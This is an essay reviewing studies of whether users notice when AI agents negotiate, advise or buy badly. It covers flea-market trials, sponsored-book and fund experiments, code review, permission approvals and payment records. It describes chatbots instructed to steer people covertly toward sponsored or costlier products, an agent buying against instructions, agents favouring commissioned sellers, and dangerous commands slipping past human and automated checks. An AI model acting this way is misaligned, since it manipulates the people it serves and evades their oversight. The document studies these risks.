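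An experiment could test why people approve an agent's wrong purchases by paying them for each correct verdict and charging them to open the list of other offers. The experimenters would vary both amounts. Half of the lists would mark the better offer, and in the other half people would have to add up fares and baggage fees to find it. If people are saving effort, they will open the list less often as the charge rises. If automation bias is the main cause, many will leave the list closed even when opening it is free. If they can't find the error, they will open the list, study it and still approve the wrong purchase unless the better offer is marked.

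## Whether people notice a worse result

The participants in those experiments knew they were supposed to judge an AI's work. Most users just look at what the agent bought or sold and move on if they feel satisfied. This check takes the least effort, but it works only if people feel less satisfied when the agent has done worse. To test whether they do, researchers have to know which result was better while the users do not.

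### One flea market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a market the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Each of 69 employees received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers and haggled with one another on Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

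Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know how the copies differed or which one would count. They filled in a survey before Anthropic revealed that the real market was one of the all-Opus copies, and then they exchanged the goods. The agents in that copy had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

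With the other copies, Anthropic could compare how the two models did for the same people and items. In the table, p is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling an item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
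| Price paid when buying an item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |
| Fairness of a deal, from 1 to 7 | 4.05 against 4.06 | not reported |

The median item sold for $12, so each price difference is about a fifth of a typical price. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was selling to the same buyer. A person with the average 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases would lose about $14 by having the weaker model, not counting deals it failed to make. Anthropic warns that the price estimates cover only the trades that happened. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, the figures overstate its skill at bargaining, though the seller still gets the higher price.

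### Why the ratings settle so little

The data are too limited to support the claim that people with the weaker model failed to notice their disadvantage. Anthropic concludes that they "didn't seem to notice", and The Decoder says in the headline of *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* that the losers don't even notice.

The most direct evidence is a ranking. The survey showed each person what their agent had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to put the four bundles in order. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people could not tell the difference, each ranking would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

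p = 2 · [C(28,17) + C(28,18) + … + C(28,28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.345

where C(28,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 28. Coin tosses would produce such a split about a third of the time, so the ranking is not good evidence that people noticed.

This result is also not good evidence that people failed to notice. Of the 28 people, 61% preferred the stronger model's bundle, but the true share could be from about 42% to 76%. With 28 people, only a split of 20 to 8 or wider counts as significant, so if the true share were 70%, the test would miss the preference almost half the time. If the true share is 61%, it would take about 170 people to show reliably that it differs from half.

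The bundles also contained different goods, so someone might reasonably prefer the Haiku bundle because it included a lamp she wanted, even if she overpaid for it. Participants also saw four results side by side, which an ordinary user can't do.

The fairness ratings are almost identical, but they measure whether a deal seemed fair, not whether the user noticed a worse result. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). If those parties are the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who thought she had sold too cheaply and paid too much would rate her sales and purchases on opposite sides of 4, and the ratings would average out. A price of $38 may also be fair for a broken bike even if another agent could have got the seller $65.

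All the participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents and jokes about their "possibly abnormal willingness" to let AI into their lives. They may have been inclined to be pleased, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic also designed, ran and reported the study. Because it sells both models, it benefits from the finding that the stronger one earns more, but less from the suggestion that customers may not notice a worse result.

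Some failures are obvious without a survey. For example, one employee's agent bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned. A low selling price is harder to spot, because $38 doesn't look wrong until someone compares it with $65.

### Asking the agent to bargain hard

Some participants gave their agents instructions such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify these people from their interviews and compared their results with everyone else's. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more. A seller who saw that would naturally conclude that the instruction had worked.

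But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic controlled for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

A user who reads the negotiation may be misled further, because the agent does change its manner when asked. One participant wanted his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so from its first post until the deal was made. A user can see from the record that her agent sounded tough, but to learn how that affected the price, she would need to see a polite agent negotiate over the same item at the same asking price.

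Such instructions may still help. People chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggressive bargaining may have traded different items from the others. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. A p-value of 0.778 on a difference of 56 cents implies a margin of error of about $3.90, so the instruction could have saved buyers as much as the stronger model did without the experiment detecting it.

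### A chatbot with books to sell

In the other experiments, the AI gave advice and the person made the choice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book each from a catalogue of 5,495. The software picked a random fifth of the books it showed and marked them as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

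One version of the chatbot did no more than list the sponsored book first. A second had instructions to persuade people to take it. A third had the same instructions, but participants saw a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label. A fourth had instructions to persuade people while hiding the attempt. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. They then learned the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and chose again.

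| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Kept the book before disclosure | Kept it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 4.00 | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chatbot, sponsored first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 4.19 | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 4.16 | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chatbot persuades, with label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 4.11 | 38.8% | 33.8% |
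| Chatbot persuades covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 4.11 | 38.2% | 33.0% |

If people picked at random, the first column would show 20%. The share for the persuasive chatbot was 34 percentage points higher than for the chatbot that only listed the sponsored book first, so the persuasive messages changed the choices of at least a third of the people who received them. The persuasive chatbot's users were about as satisfied as people whom nobody had tried to persuade.

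Fewer than a quarter of them reported any bias, and even that figure probably overstates how many noticed it. When the software had only moved the sponsored books to the front, about 11% of people reported bias, but they did little better than guessing when asked which books it had favoured. People who noticed the persuasive chatbot's bias were much more accurate, and on average 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

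Readers who saw the label chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. A moderate benefit remains possible, because the 95% interval runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, and the labelled group took part about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half of the readers who saw the label chose a sponsored book, and only 40% reported bias or promotion, even though the experimenters had told them about it in advance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with how the chatbot described the alternatives.

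Those descriptions help explain why satisfaction was a poor guide. The chatbot praised sponsored books, but the techniques that best predicted a sponsored choice were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A reader who felt she had picked the best of the five was relying on a comparison written by the chatbot that was promoting the sponsored books. The sponsored descriptions were 67 words longer on average, a crude sign that readers could have noticed, but the gap was only 29 words in the covert version.

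Because the software chose the sponsored books at random, they were on average no worse than the rest. The experiment therefore shows that people often fail to notice steering, which is not quite the same as failing to notice a worse result. Their later choices suggest that most found what they got acceptable. In the group with the unlabelled, openly persuasive chatbot, 152 of 404 people first chose to keep their book rather than take a dollar. After the disclosure, 126 of them still kept it and 26 switched to the dollar, while five people switched from the dollar to the book. But nearly two-thirds of the group had preferred the dollar from the start, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most people in every group chose the dollar, so the similar rates across groups are weak evidence that the persuaded readers had found a good match.

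### Spending more and trusting less

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal gave 265 people in a laboratory €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they did not spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products.

People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched. The increase was largest with the steering version, at over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in the Amazon ratings of what people bought. The chatbot users paid more, but it is less certain that they got a worse deal, because ratings are a rough measure of quality and a more expensive T-shirt may last longer than its rating suggests.

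Chatbot users reported less trust and found the task harder than people who searched, yet they spent more and did not detect the steering. Some of the extra spending may have happened even without sales talk, since Zac and Gal also report that chatbots shift attention from best sellers to established brands, which often cost more.

### A fund that is worse in every market

Books and T-shirts leave room for taste. To remove it, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a choice with one right answer. Investors first decided how much of a fixed income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A took a commission of 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units and 3%. For a payment of x units, the final value is

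(x − commission) · (1 − fee) · G

where G is the growth of the index and is the same for both. An investor who pays in 100 units each time gets 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 times G from A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 times G from B. B therefore pays 2.2% more whatever the market does. With payments of 50, A wins by 43.7 to 42.7. The two are equal at 66.7, so for any whole number of units one provider is strictly better, and it doesn't matter how the investor feels about risk.

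Without advice, 64% of investors picked the better of two providers. The table shows the share who did so when an adviser had a reason to promote one of them. The chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini.

| Adviser | Promotes the better provider | Promotes the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90% | 35% |
| Lay person on commission | 80% | 49% |
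| Financial professional on commission | 82% | 38% |

Telling investors that the bank might gain from their decision made no detectable difference. The notice did not specify which choice would pay the bank, so it gave investors a reason for doubt without indicating which option to favor. Being good at the task did not protect them much either. Among investors for whom B was better, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted A.

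People were slightly more satisfied, on average, when the advice was better. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the neutral chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot scored 3.98 and 3.76. The difference for the neutral chatbot is statistically significant, but it is of little use to an individual trying to judge the advice they received. If individual ratings typically vary by about a point around the average (an assumption), a person given good advice would be more satisfied than a person given bad advice in only about 59% of random pairs.

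The average may also hide who was dissatisfied. About a third of the people whom the neutral chatbot steered towards the worse provider chose the better one anyway. If they rated the advice one point lower, and everyone who chose the worse provider was as satisfied as the people given good advice, the average would drop by the observed third of a point. Dissatisfaction would then have been a warning sign only for people who had already avoided the worse provider. We can't tell from the published averages whether this happened.

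A company with many customers can make better use of the same ratings. On the same assumption about spread, it could detect the difference with roughly 145 ratings of each kind. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low satisfaction could prompt an audit or a human review, but could not replace comparing the products themselves.

These investors had little to gain by checking the chatbot's recommendation. With average market growth, choosing the worse provider cost someone who invested the full 100 units about 6p, or about ten seconds' work at the study's average pay. Accepting the recommendation was close to rational for anyone who needed longer than that to do the sum. The experiment therefore shows how easily advice sways people when they have little to gain by checking it, but not how they would treat a real pension.

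### From taking advice to handing over the choice

Readers and investors in these experiments could see the alternatives, and the AI had to persuade them. An agent with permission to buy doesn't have to persuade anyone, so the 61% of readers who took a sponsored book can't serve as an estimate of how often a shopping agent would buy one. That rate depends mainly on how far the agent follows an operator's instructions, as in the earlier tests with sponsored flights.

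Delegation probably makes a worse result harder to notice, because the user never sees the other four books. But a user whose agent buys silently may judge her book more critically than one who has just heard an enthusiastic chatbot list reasons to like it. That advantage disappears if the agent's closing message praises the purchase.

Project Deal is the only one of these experiments in which people let an agent handle the whole transaction, but its ranking test is by far the smallest. A better test would give several hundred people the same item and vary only the price their agent got. Each person would see one result, as in ordinary life, and rate the agent. Half of them would then see the price the other model got and rate their own agent again. The first ratings would show whether people notice a bad deal on their own, and the second would show how much their satisfaction depended on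 having nothing to compare it with.

### Whether a satisfied user has been harmed

One can object that if a user likes her book, or is glad to be rid of the bike, nobody else can call her worse off. This objection has force for matters of taste. The sponsored books were as good as the others on average, and most readers who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning it was sponsored.

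Whether the bike's seller is worse off depends on the comparison. She made $38 and got rid of a broken bike, so she is better off than if she had never used an agent. But she is $27 worse off than she would have been with the other model. The buyer kept that money, though she never decided to give it to him. "Harm" may be too strong a word for this at a flea market among colleagues, but it seems less of an overstatement when someone sells a car or negotiates a salary the same way.

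The objection doesn't hold for the fund, because both providers offer the same investment and one leaves the investor with more money in every possible market. Unless she prefers having less money, her satisfaction with the other provider only means that she doesn't know about the difference.

A reasonable test of harm is whether the user would still be satisfied if she knew about the manipulation. By that standard, most of the readers who kept their book were unharmed, and the 26 who gave it up after the disclosure may have been harmed. But they may have given it up because they resented the manipulation, even if they thought no less of the book.

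A user can accept the objection entirely and still have a poor check. If she asks only whether she is content, and not whether her agent did as well as it could, she has no reason to prefer a better agent. A provider that quietly switched to a weaker model might then lose few customers, which is the usual problem with credence goods. She needs one figure from outside the conversation. For the bike, that could be what similar ones sold for last month. For the fund, it is the result of the two multiplications above, which take about a minute. Doing them would have earned an investor in the experiment about 6p. On a £50,000 pension with the same fees and monthly payments of 100 units, it would be worth about £1,100.

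## Agents in everyday use: supervision, records and legal duties

Outside experiments, users decide for themselves whether to look for such a figure. Researchers who watch them can count how often they check but can seldom tell why, because users choose their own tasks, tools and habits.

### Supervising an agent in a laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It describes three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it beforehand with limits and guidance. The laboratory team was testing agents on routine analyses, so its members probably checked the agents more closely than ordinary users would.

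An audit found an error in a run that the team had at first counted as a success. The agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance.

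For a scientist this is a failure, because a scientific result needs a valid method. A traveller might not mind if her agent found the £109 flight by luck, because she still has the ticket she wanted. But one lucky result is a poor reason to let the agent book the next trip, so auditing the method matters more to someone who will use the agent again.

Auditing what agents did takes time. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five agents worked together to name the two cities, among the birthplaces of American presidents, that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which take about half an hour to read.

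A well-chosen cue can make monitoring much quicker. One researcher checked an agent's work by looking at a graph of a walking fly's front legs, which should swing alternately. If the two lines do not rise and fall in turn, the agent is analysing the wrong data. But the graph can still look right when the agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen if it mixes up programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one. The team did not watch its agents continuously, so this example is better evidence of what makes a good cue than of whether people can supervise agents live.

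Steering an agent also takes effort. The team debated how much of the scientific method to write into a request. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse request but used more tokens with a detailed one. A detailed request also leaves more of the work to the user, because spelling out every step requires planning the analysis first.

### What checking looks like in use

Getting the evidence needed to check an agent's work can take longer than judging it. For *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for data analysis, on their own tissue images for about an hour each. All ten checked the agent's work by looking at images, but the agent produced only static ones, so four opened an image viewer they already knew. One asked the agent for a script to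 open the viewer. The script failed repeatedly, and the scientist got a working view 24 minutes after the first failure.

Hugie and colleagues rated 209 moments by how closely the scientist looked at a result. The scientist only glanced at the result in 104 of them and went on without looking in eight. Eight of the ten scientists had trouble following what the agent was doing. One stopped a run for that reason, although the agent had already produced the processed image, which later proved to be sound.

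Scientists did not always recognise a fault when they saw it. One saw unusually large cells in the viewer and attributed them to the tissue, but the agent had chosen a method that did not suit that tissue. Another suspected an error, compared the output with the raw image and found that the agent was right.

Scientists who inspected the agent's work more closely expected less help from agents, with a rank correlation of −0.83 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Close inspection may have shown them the agent's limits, or people who were already sceptical may have inspected more closely. Difficult data could also have caused both. The study covered ten scientists, each working on a different dataset, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Nobody independently audited the results, so it is unknown whether the scientists who inspected most closely made the best judgements.

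Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. For *Alignment Debt* (2025), Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys surveyed 411 users of AI tools in Kenya and Nigeria. 84.6% said they checked answers against an outside source, most often Google, and the typical respondent used one source. Respondents were recruited through social media advertisements and university and professional networks. About 95% were under 35 and 85% had been to college or university, so they do not represent either country's population. The questions were about tools such as ChatGPT and did not focus on agents.

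The 84.6% is also easy to misread, because the survey counted as a checker anyone who named an outside source, whether that person looks up one answer in fifty or every answer. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, where software recorded the pages people opened, about a third of participants consulted no source other than an AI.

Oyemike and colleagues use "alignment debt" for the extra work people do when an AI tool does not fit their language, connection or needs. Among people who complained of wrong, misleading or unsourced answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. Doubt may lead people to check, but people who check also find more errors to complain about. People with slow or weak connections checked slightly less often than the others (80.7% compared with 87.2%). This would be expected if poor connections made checking harder, but the gap is small enough that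 it could be due to chance.

### When agents produce more than people can review

Programmers leave better records of their checking than shoppers do. They submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output (a "2x mandate"). AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

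People reviewed many more pull requests even though the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Suppose the company began with 100 pull requests a week, of which people reviewed 89. At 3.1 times the volume and a 68% review rate, they would review 211, more than twice as many as before, and the number without human review would rise from 11 to 99.

AI-written pull requests passed review as often as others, after allowing for the author, month and size of the change. This could mean that they were as good, or that busy reviewers let more faults through. Reviewers did examine the AI-written changes, which drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites another analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, which found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

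The company's experience matches what the model of Huang and colleagues would predict for people short of time, who delegate work they can neither do nor check properly. It does not confirm the model, because the mandate, the tools and the workload all changed together, and the company later introduced automatic approval. Some changes went without human review because the company's process skipped it, regardless of how useful any reviewer thought a check would be.

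*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the median gap in review rates between these and pull requests with such traces was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so the unweighted comparison can mislead.

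For example, suppose one prolific programmer submits 90 AI-written changes, and colleagues review 70% of them. Ten other programmers submit one each, and colleagues review eight of those ten. The review rate is 71% across all changes, but the average of the programmers' individual rates is 79%. The lower rate would then reflect who uses AI most and how their colleagues treat them, and might have little to do with AI.

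*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have concentrated on the contributors they knew least. But newcomers may submit smaller and safer changes, and the speed of approval alone does not show whether reviewers were careless.

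### Approving everything

Many agents ask permission before they act, so their developers can count how often users refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command and reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests.

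If 97% of commands are safe, a user who reads every one carefully will approve 97%, so an approval rate that high does not prove that people have stopped reading. To find out how carefully people read, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

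An automated check, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own system, blocked 937 (89.0%) of the same commands. Adding human approval of every command would have made almost no difference, because people caught only six that the check missed, for a combined total of 943 (89.6%). The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. Anthropic also sells the product and used these figures to justify making the automated check the default in August 2026. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant confirmations tire people out, but points out that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

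Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs across all sessions. The company could have measured the new default's effect by giving it to a random half of its users for a month and comparing the two halves.

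People's greater readiness to reject a plan is consistent with plans being easier to check. The agent presents a plan once, in ordinary language, before doing anything, and the user knows better than anyone whether it suits her. But a rejected plan may have been sound, since some users in the plan-then-execute experiment made a sound plan worse.

Supervision habits also differ with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% against 5% for newer users, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki. They may have stopped approving each action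 and started intervening when something looks wrong.

Part of the difference could come from which users keep using the agent. Suppose a fifth of new users always let the agent approve its own actions, the rest never do, and nobody changes habits. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, it will make up 40% of the users who do, and the difference would not be evidence of growing trust.

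None of these counts measures whether the agent's choices matched the user's preferences. A check on dangerous commands is not designed to stop an agent from buying an acceptable ticket when a better one is available.

### What a signed payment can prove

A user who did not check in time may want to dispute the purchase, and then she needs records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a standard for producing them. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, describes one mode in which the user approves the finished purchase and another in which she approves limits and leaves the agent to buy. The Lisbon booking would go like this in the second mode:

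1. The agent turns the request into limits, such as a maximum of £150 and a date when the permission expires. It sends them to a screen controlled by ordinary code, without a language model. There the user reads and signs two "open mandates", one covering what the agent may buy and one covering how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
2. The agent picks a flight, and the seller sends back an itemised checkout with the seller's signature.
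3. The agent signs two "closed mandates" for this one purchase. They contain a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that would no longer match if anyone changed the price.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details compares the purchase with her payment limits, as does the card network where there is one. If everything fits, the agent receives a payment credential.
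5. The seller confirms that the hash matches its own checkout and that the purchase meets every limit on what the agent may buy. The seller's payment processor confirms that the credential covers this purchase.
6. The seller returns a receipt for the checkout, and the processor returns a signed receipt for the payment.

If the user is present, she sees the finished checkout and approves it herself, so the open mandates are unnecessary.

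The limits can be fairly detailed. For payments, *AP2 Protocol Explained*, a guide from the vendor Eco, lists budgets, amount ranges, permitted payees and dates. For purchases, Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* adds permitted sellers and acceptable items. The AP2 specification also allows new kinds of limit if somebody defines how to test them. A limit on departure times would be easy to test, but "the lowest qualifying total" would be much harder because each seller sees only its own checkout.

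The table shows what these records could settle if the traveller complained about her ticket.

| Complaint | What the records show |
|---|---|
| "I never approved a purchase" | whether a valid approval exists |
| "It cost more than £150" | the approved limit and the price charged |
| "The seller changed the price afterwards" | the checkout as the seller signed it |
| "It leaves too early" | a breach, if the approved limits included a departure time |
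| "A better flight was available" | nothing, because the other offers are not in the records |

Cryptography cannot change the last row. The agent could buy the £118 ticket under the same £150 limit on two afternoons that differ only in whether the £109 flight is on sale. Apart from dates and reference numbers, the mandates and receipts would be identical, so they cannot show on which afternoon the agent chose badly. They prove that the purchase was permitted, but to prove that it was the best one, the user would also need the offers the agent could have chosen and some statement of how she ranks them.

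AP2's website nevertheless promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". In the second mode, the user signs a set of limits that the agent wrote. If the agent turned "after noon" into "after 15:00" and she signed without noticing, the records would prove that she had agreed to the mistake. The specification leaves open how the agent works out what she wants.

Signed records also protect sellers. PayPal says they give merchants "dispute-grade evidence". A traveller who approved a generous limit may find it harder to reverse a purchase within that limit, because the seller can produce her approval.

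How far the records can be trusted also depends on who keeps and verifies them. AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, so the company that runs the agent could also hold the payment details and check whether the agent complied. Verifiers may rely on a trusted list of agent providers instead of a credential belonging to the user, in which case they seem to be taking the provider's word that the user approved. The specification does not cover how long companies must keep the records, how a user retrieves them or how to resolve a dispute. AP2's *Core Concepts* leaves the payment networks to establish principles of accountability.

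### Connecting the records, and a bill in the Senate

Accurate records can still leave a dispute unresolved if nothing connects them. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, and the shop accepts the order because the user gave the agent general access to her account weeks earlier. The shop has a record of a valid order, the payment service has a record of a valid charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy.

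Luitel's remedy is to give each task a signed statement of what the user allowed and a reference number that appears in every company's records. The shop would check the statement before taking the money. AP2 supplies part of this, since a seller that follows it must receive a mandate before completing the sale. AP2 does not help with shops that accept an ordinary login.

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. According to Luitel, the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one authorised to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. It would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority and to keep auditable records. The bill had not become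 law when Luitel wrote about it in late August.

Luitel objects that the bill would not expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the records of the shop and the payment service. Even linked records might omit the 39 offers that the traveller's agent did not choose. NIST's early work would not fill the gap soon, because its February 2026 draft proposes starting with agents inside organisations and covering agents that act for individual consumers later.

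### Authority and loyalty

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that under American agency law an agent has authority to do what the principal asked and whatever the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for it. Suppose someone tells a human assistant to send a parcel by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he is liable for the extra $50.

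A human agent also owes a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit and not profiting from the position. Riedl and Desai give the example of a buyer who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450 but buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the agent's authority, and an AP2 record would show it as correct. A human agent who did the same would breach the duty of loyalty.

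An agent can choose a more expensive option and still serve its user. The $95 courier may do so, while the $450 purchase serves somebody else, and the price alone cannot distinguish the two cases. An agent may also favor a seller for reasons unrelated to money. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent pays more to buy from a seller committed to ending animal cruelty, because training gave the model that value. They argue that this choice would also fall short of what the law requires of a human agent if it deprives the user of a benefit. On that view, a default choice can raise a question of loyalty even when no company planned it.

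These duties are hard to apply to software because a program cannot agree to act under a principal's control or face penalties for misconduct, as a human agent does. Riedl and Desai consider it unresolved how far liability would extend to the company that trained or deployed the agent. They also note that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked instructions from platforms and developers above those from users. A shopping agent that followed this ranking could obey a hidden instruction to favour a seller.

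In agency law, "disclosure" usually means that the agent tells the seller it represents a principal, so that the seller can decide whether to deal with that principal. If the agent hides this, the seller may hold the agent responsible for payment. Riedl and Desai think ordinary online payment systems will meet most of this need, since sellers already ask for proof that somebody can pay. Telling the user who is paying the agent, for example through a commission, falls under the duty of loyalty instead.

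Suppose a booking platform pays agent developers 5% of each sale (an invented rate). If every airline takes part, the developer earns £5.90 on the £118 ticket and £5.45 on the £109 one, a difference of 45p in favour of the more expensive ticket. If only the large airline takes part, the difference is £5.90. A notice that "we may earn a commission" reads the same in both cases, so the traveller would also need to know whether the commission differs between the offers, and what it was on the ones the agent rejected.

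Even that would not prove the commission influenced the choice, because the developer might never have told the model about it. But she would know when an outside comparison is worth making. The experiments with sponsored books and investment funds suggest that a general warning would help much less.

### Who should pay for checking

Providers could bear more of the cost of checking by testing their agents, keeping usable records and, as a form of bonding, compensating users for certain failures.

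A provider that has to cover the losses from an agent's mistakes has a good financial reason to check the agent's work. With the earlier invented odds, one ticket in ten breaks a stated limit, at an average loss of £4 per booking. An automated judge that costs 30p a run and performs as GPT-5.5 did on the harder part of AgentHorizon would catch 90% of the bad tickets but also reject 28% of the good ones. If staff at £15 an hour spend five minutes on each rejected ticket and correct every real breach in time, their work adds about 43p per booking. The provider would then spend 73p per booking to prevent £3.60 of losses. If the user bears the losses instead, the provider saves 73p by not checking.

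Field evidence shows that users often lack the time or means to check an agent's work well. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They propose that providers and the organisations using agents share the burden. Providers would make it easy to trace each part of a result back to the steps behind it. Organisations would give their staff the time and authority to act on what they find, and would demand access to logs and the right to independent review.

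The main objection is that a provider cannot know whether the user got what she would have preferred. If a provider had to compensate every disappointed customer, a traveller whose plans changed could claim that she had always wanted a morning flight. Similarly, Riedl and Desai argue that sellers would stop dealing with agents if customers could keep the good bargains and refuse to be bound by the rest.

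Liability could also make agents more cautious in ways that harm users. A provider that has to pay when customers complain has a reason to steer them towards the famous airline, because fewer will question that choice. This would strengthen a default that users already have trouble noticing. Providers would also pass on their costs, so people who book cheap, simple trips might pay for checks they would sensibly skip. Users who expect compensation might check even less, including the details that only they can judge.

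A provider that checks its own agent has an interest in finding few faults, which is a reason to give independent reviewers access to the records. But fuller records reduce the user's privacy, because a log of every offer and instruction is also a detailed account of the user's life.

These objections are stronger for matters of taste than for disputes a record can settle. A provider can reasonably pay the user when a booking does not exist or breaks a limit she approved, since both are easy to verify and neither depends on what she says afterwards. It can also disclose the commission on each offer and save the offers the agent received for as long as the user can still cancel or complain. The traveller would still have to decide whether she would fly with the small airline, but she could consult the 40 offers when deciding.
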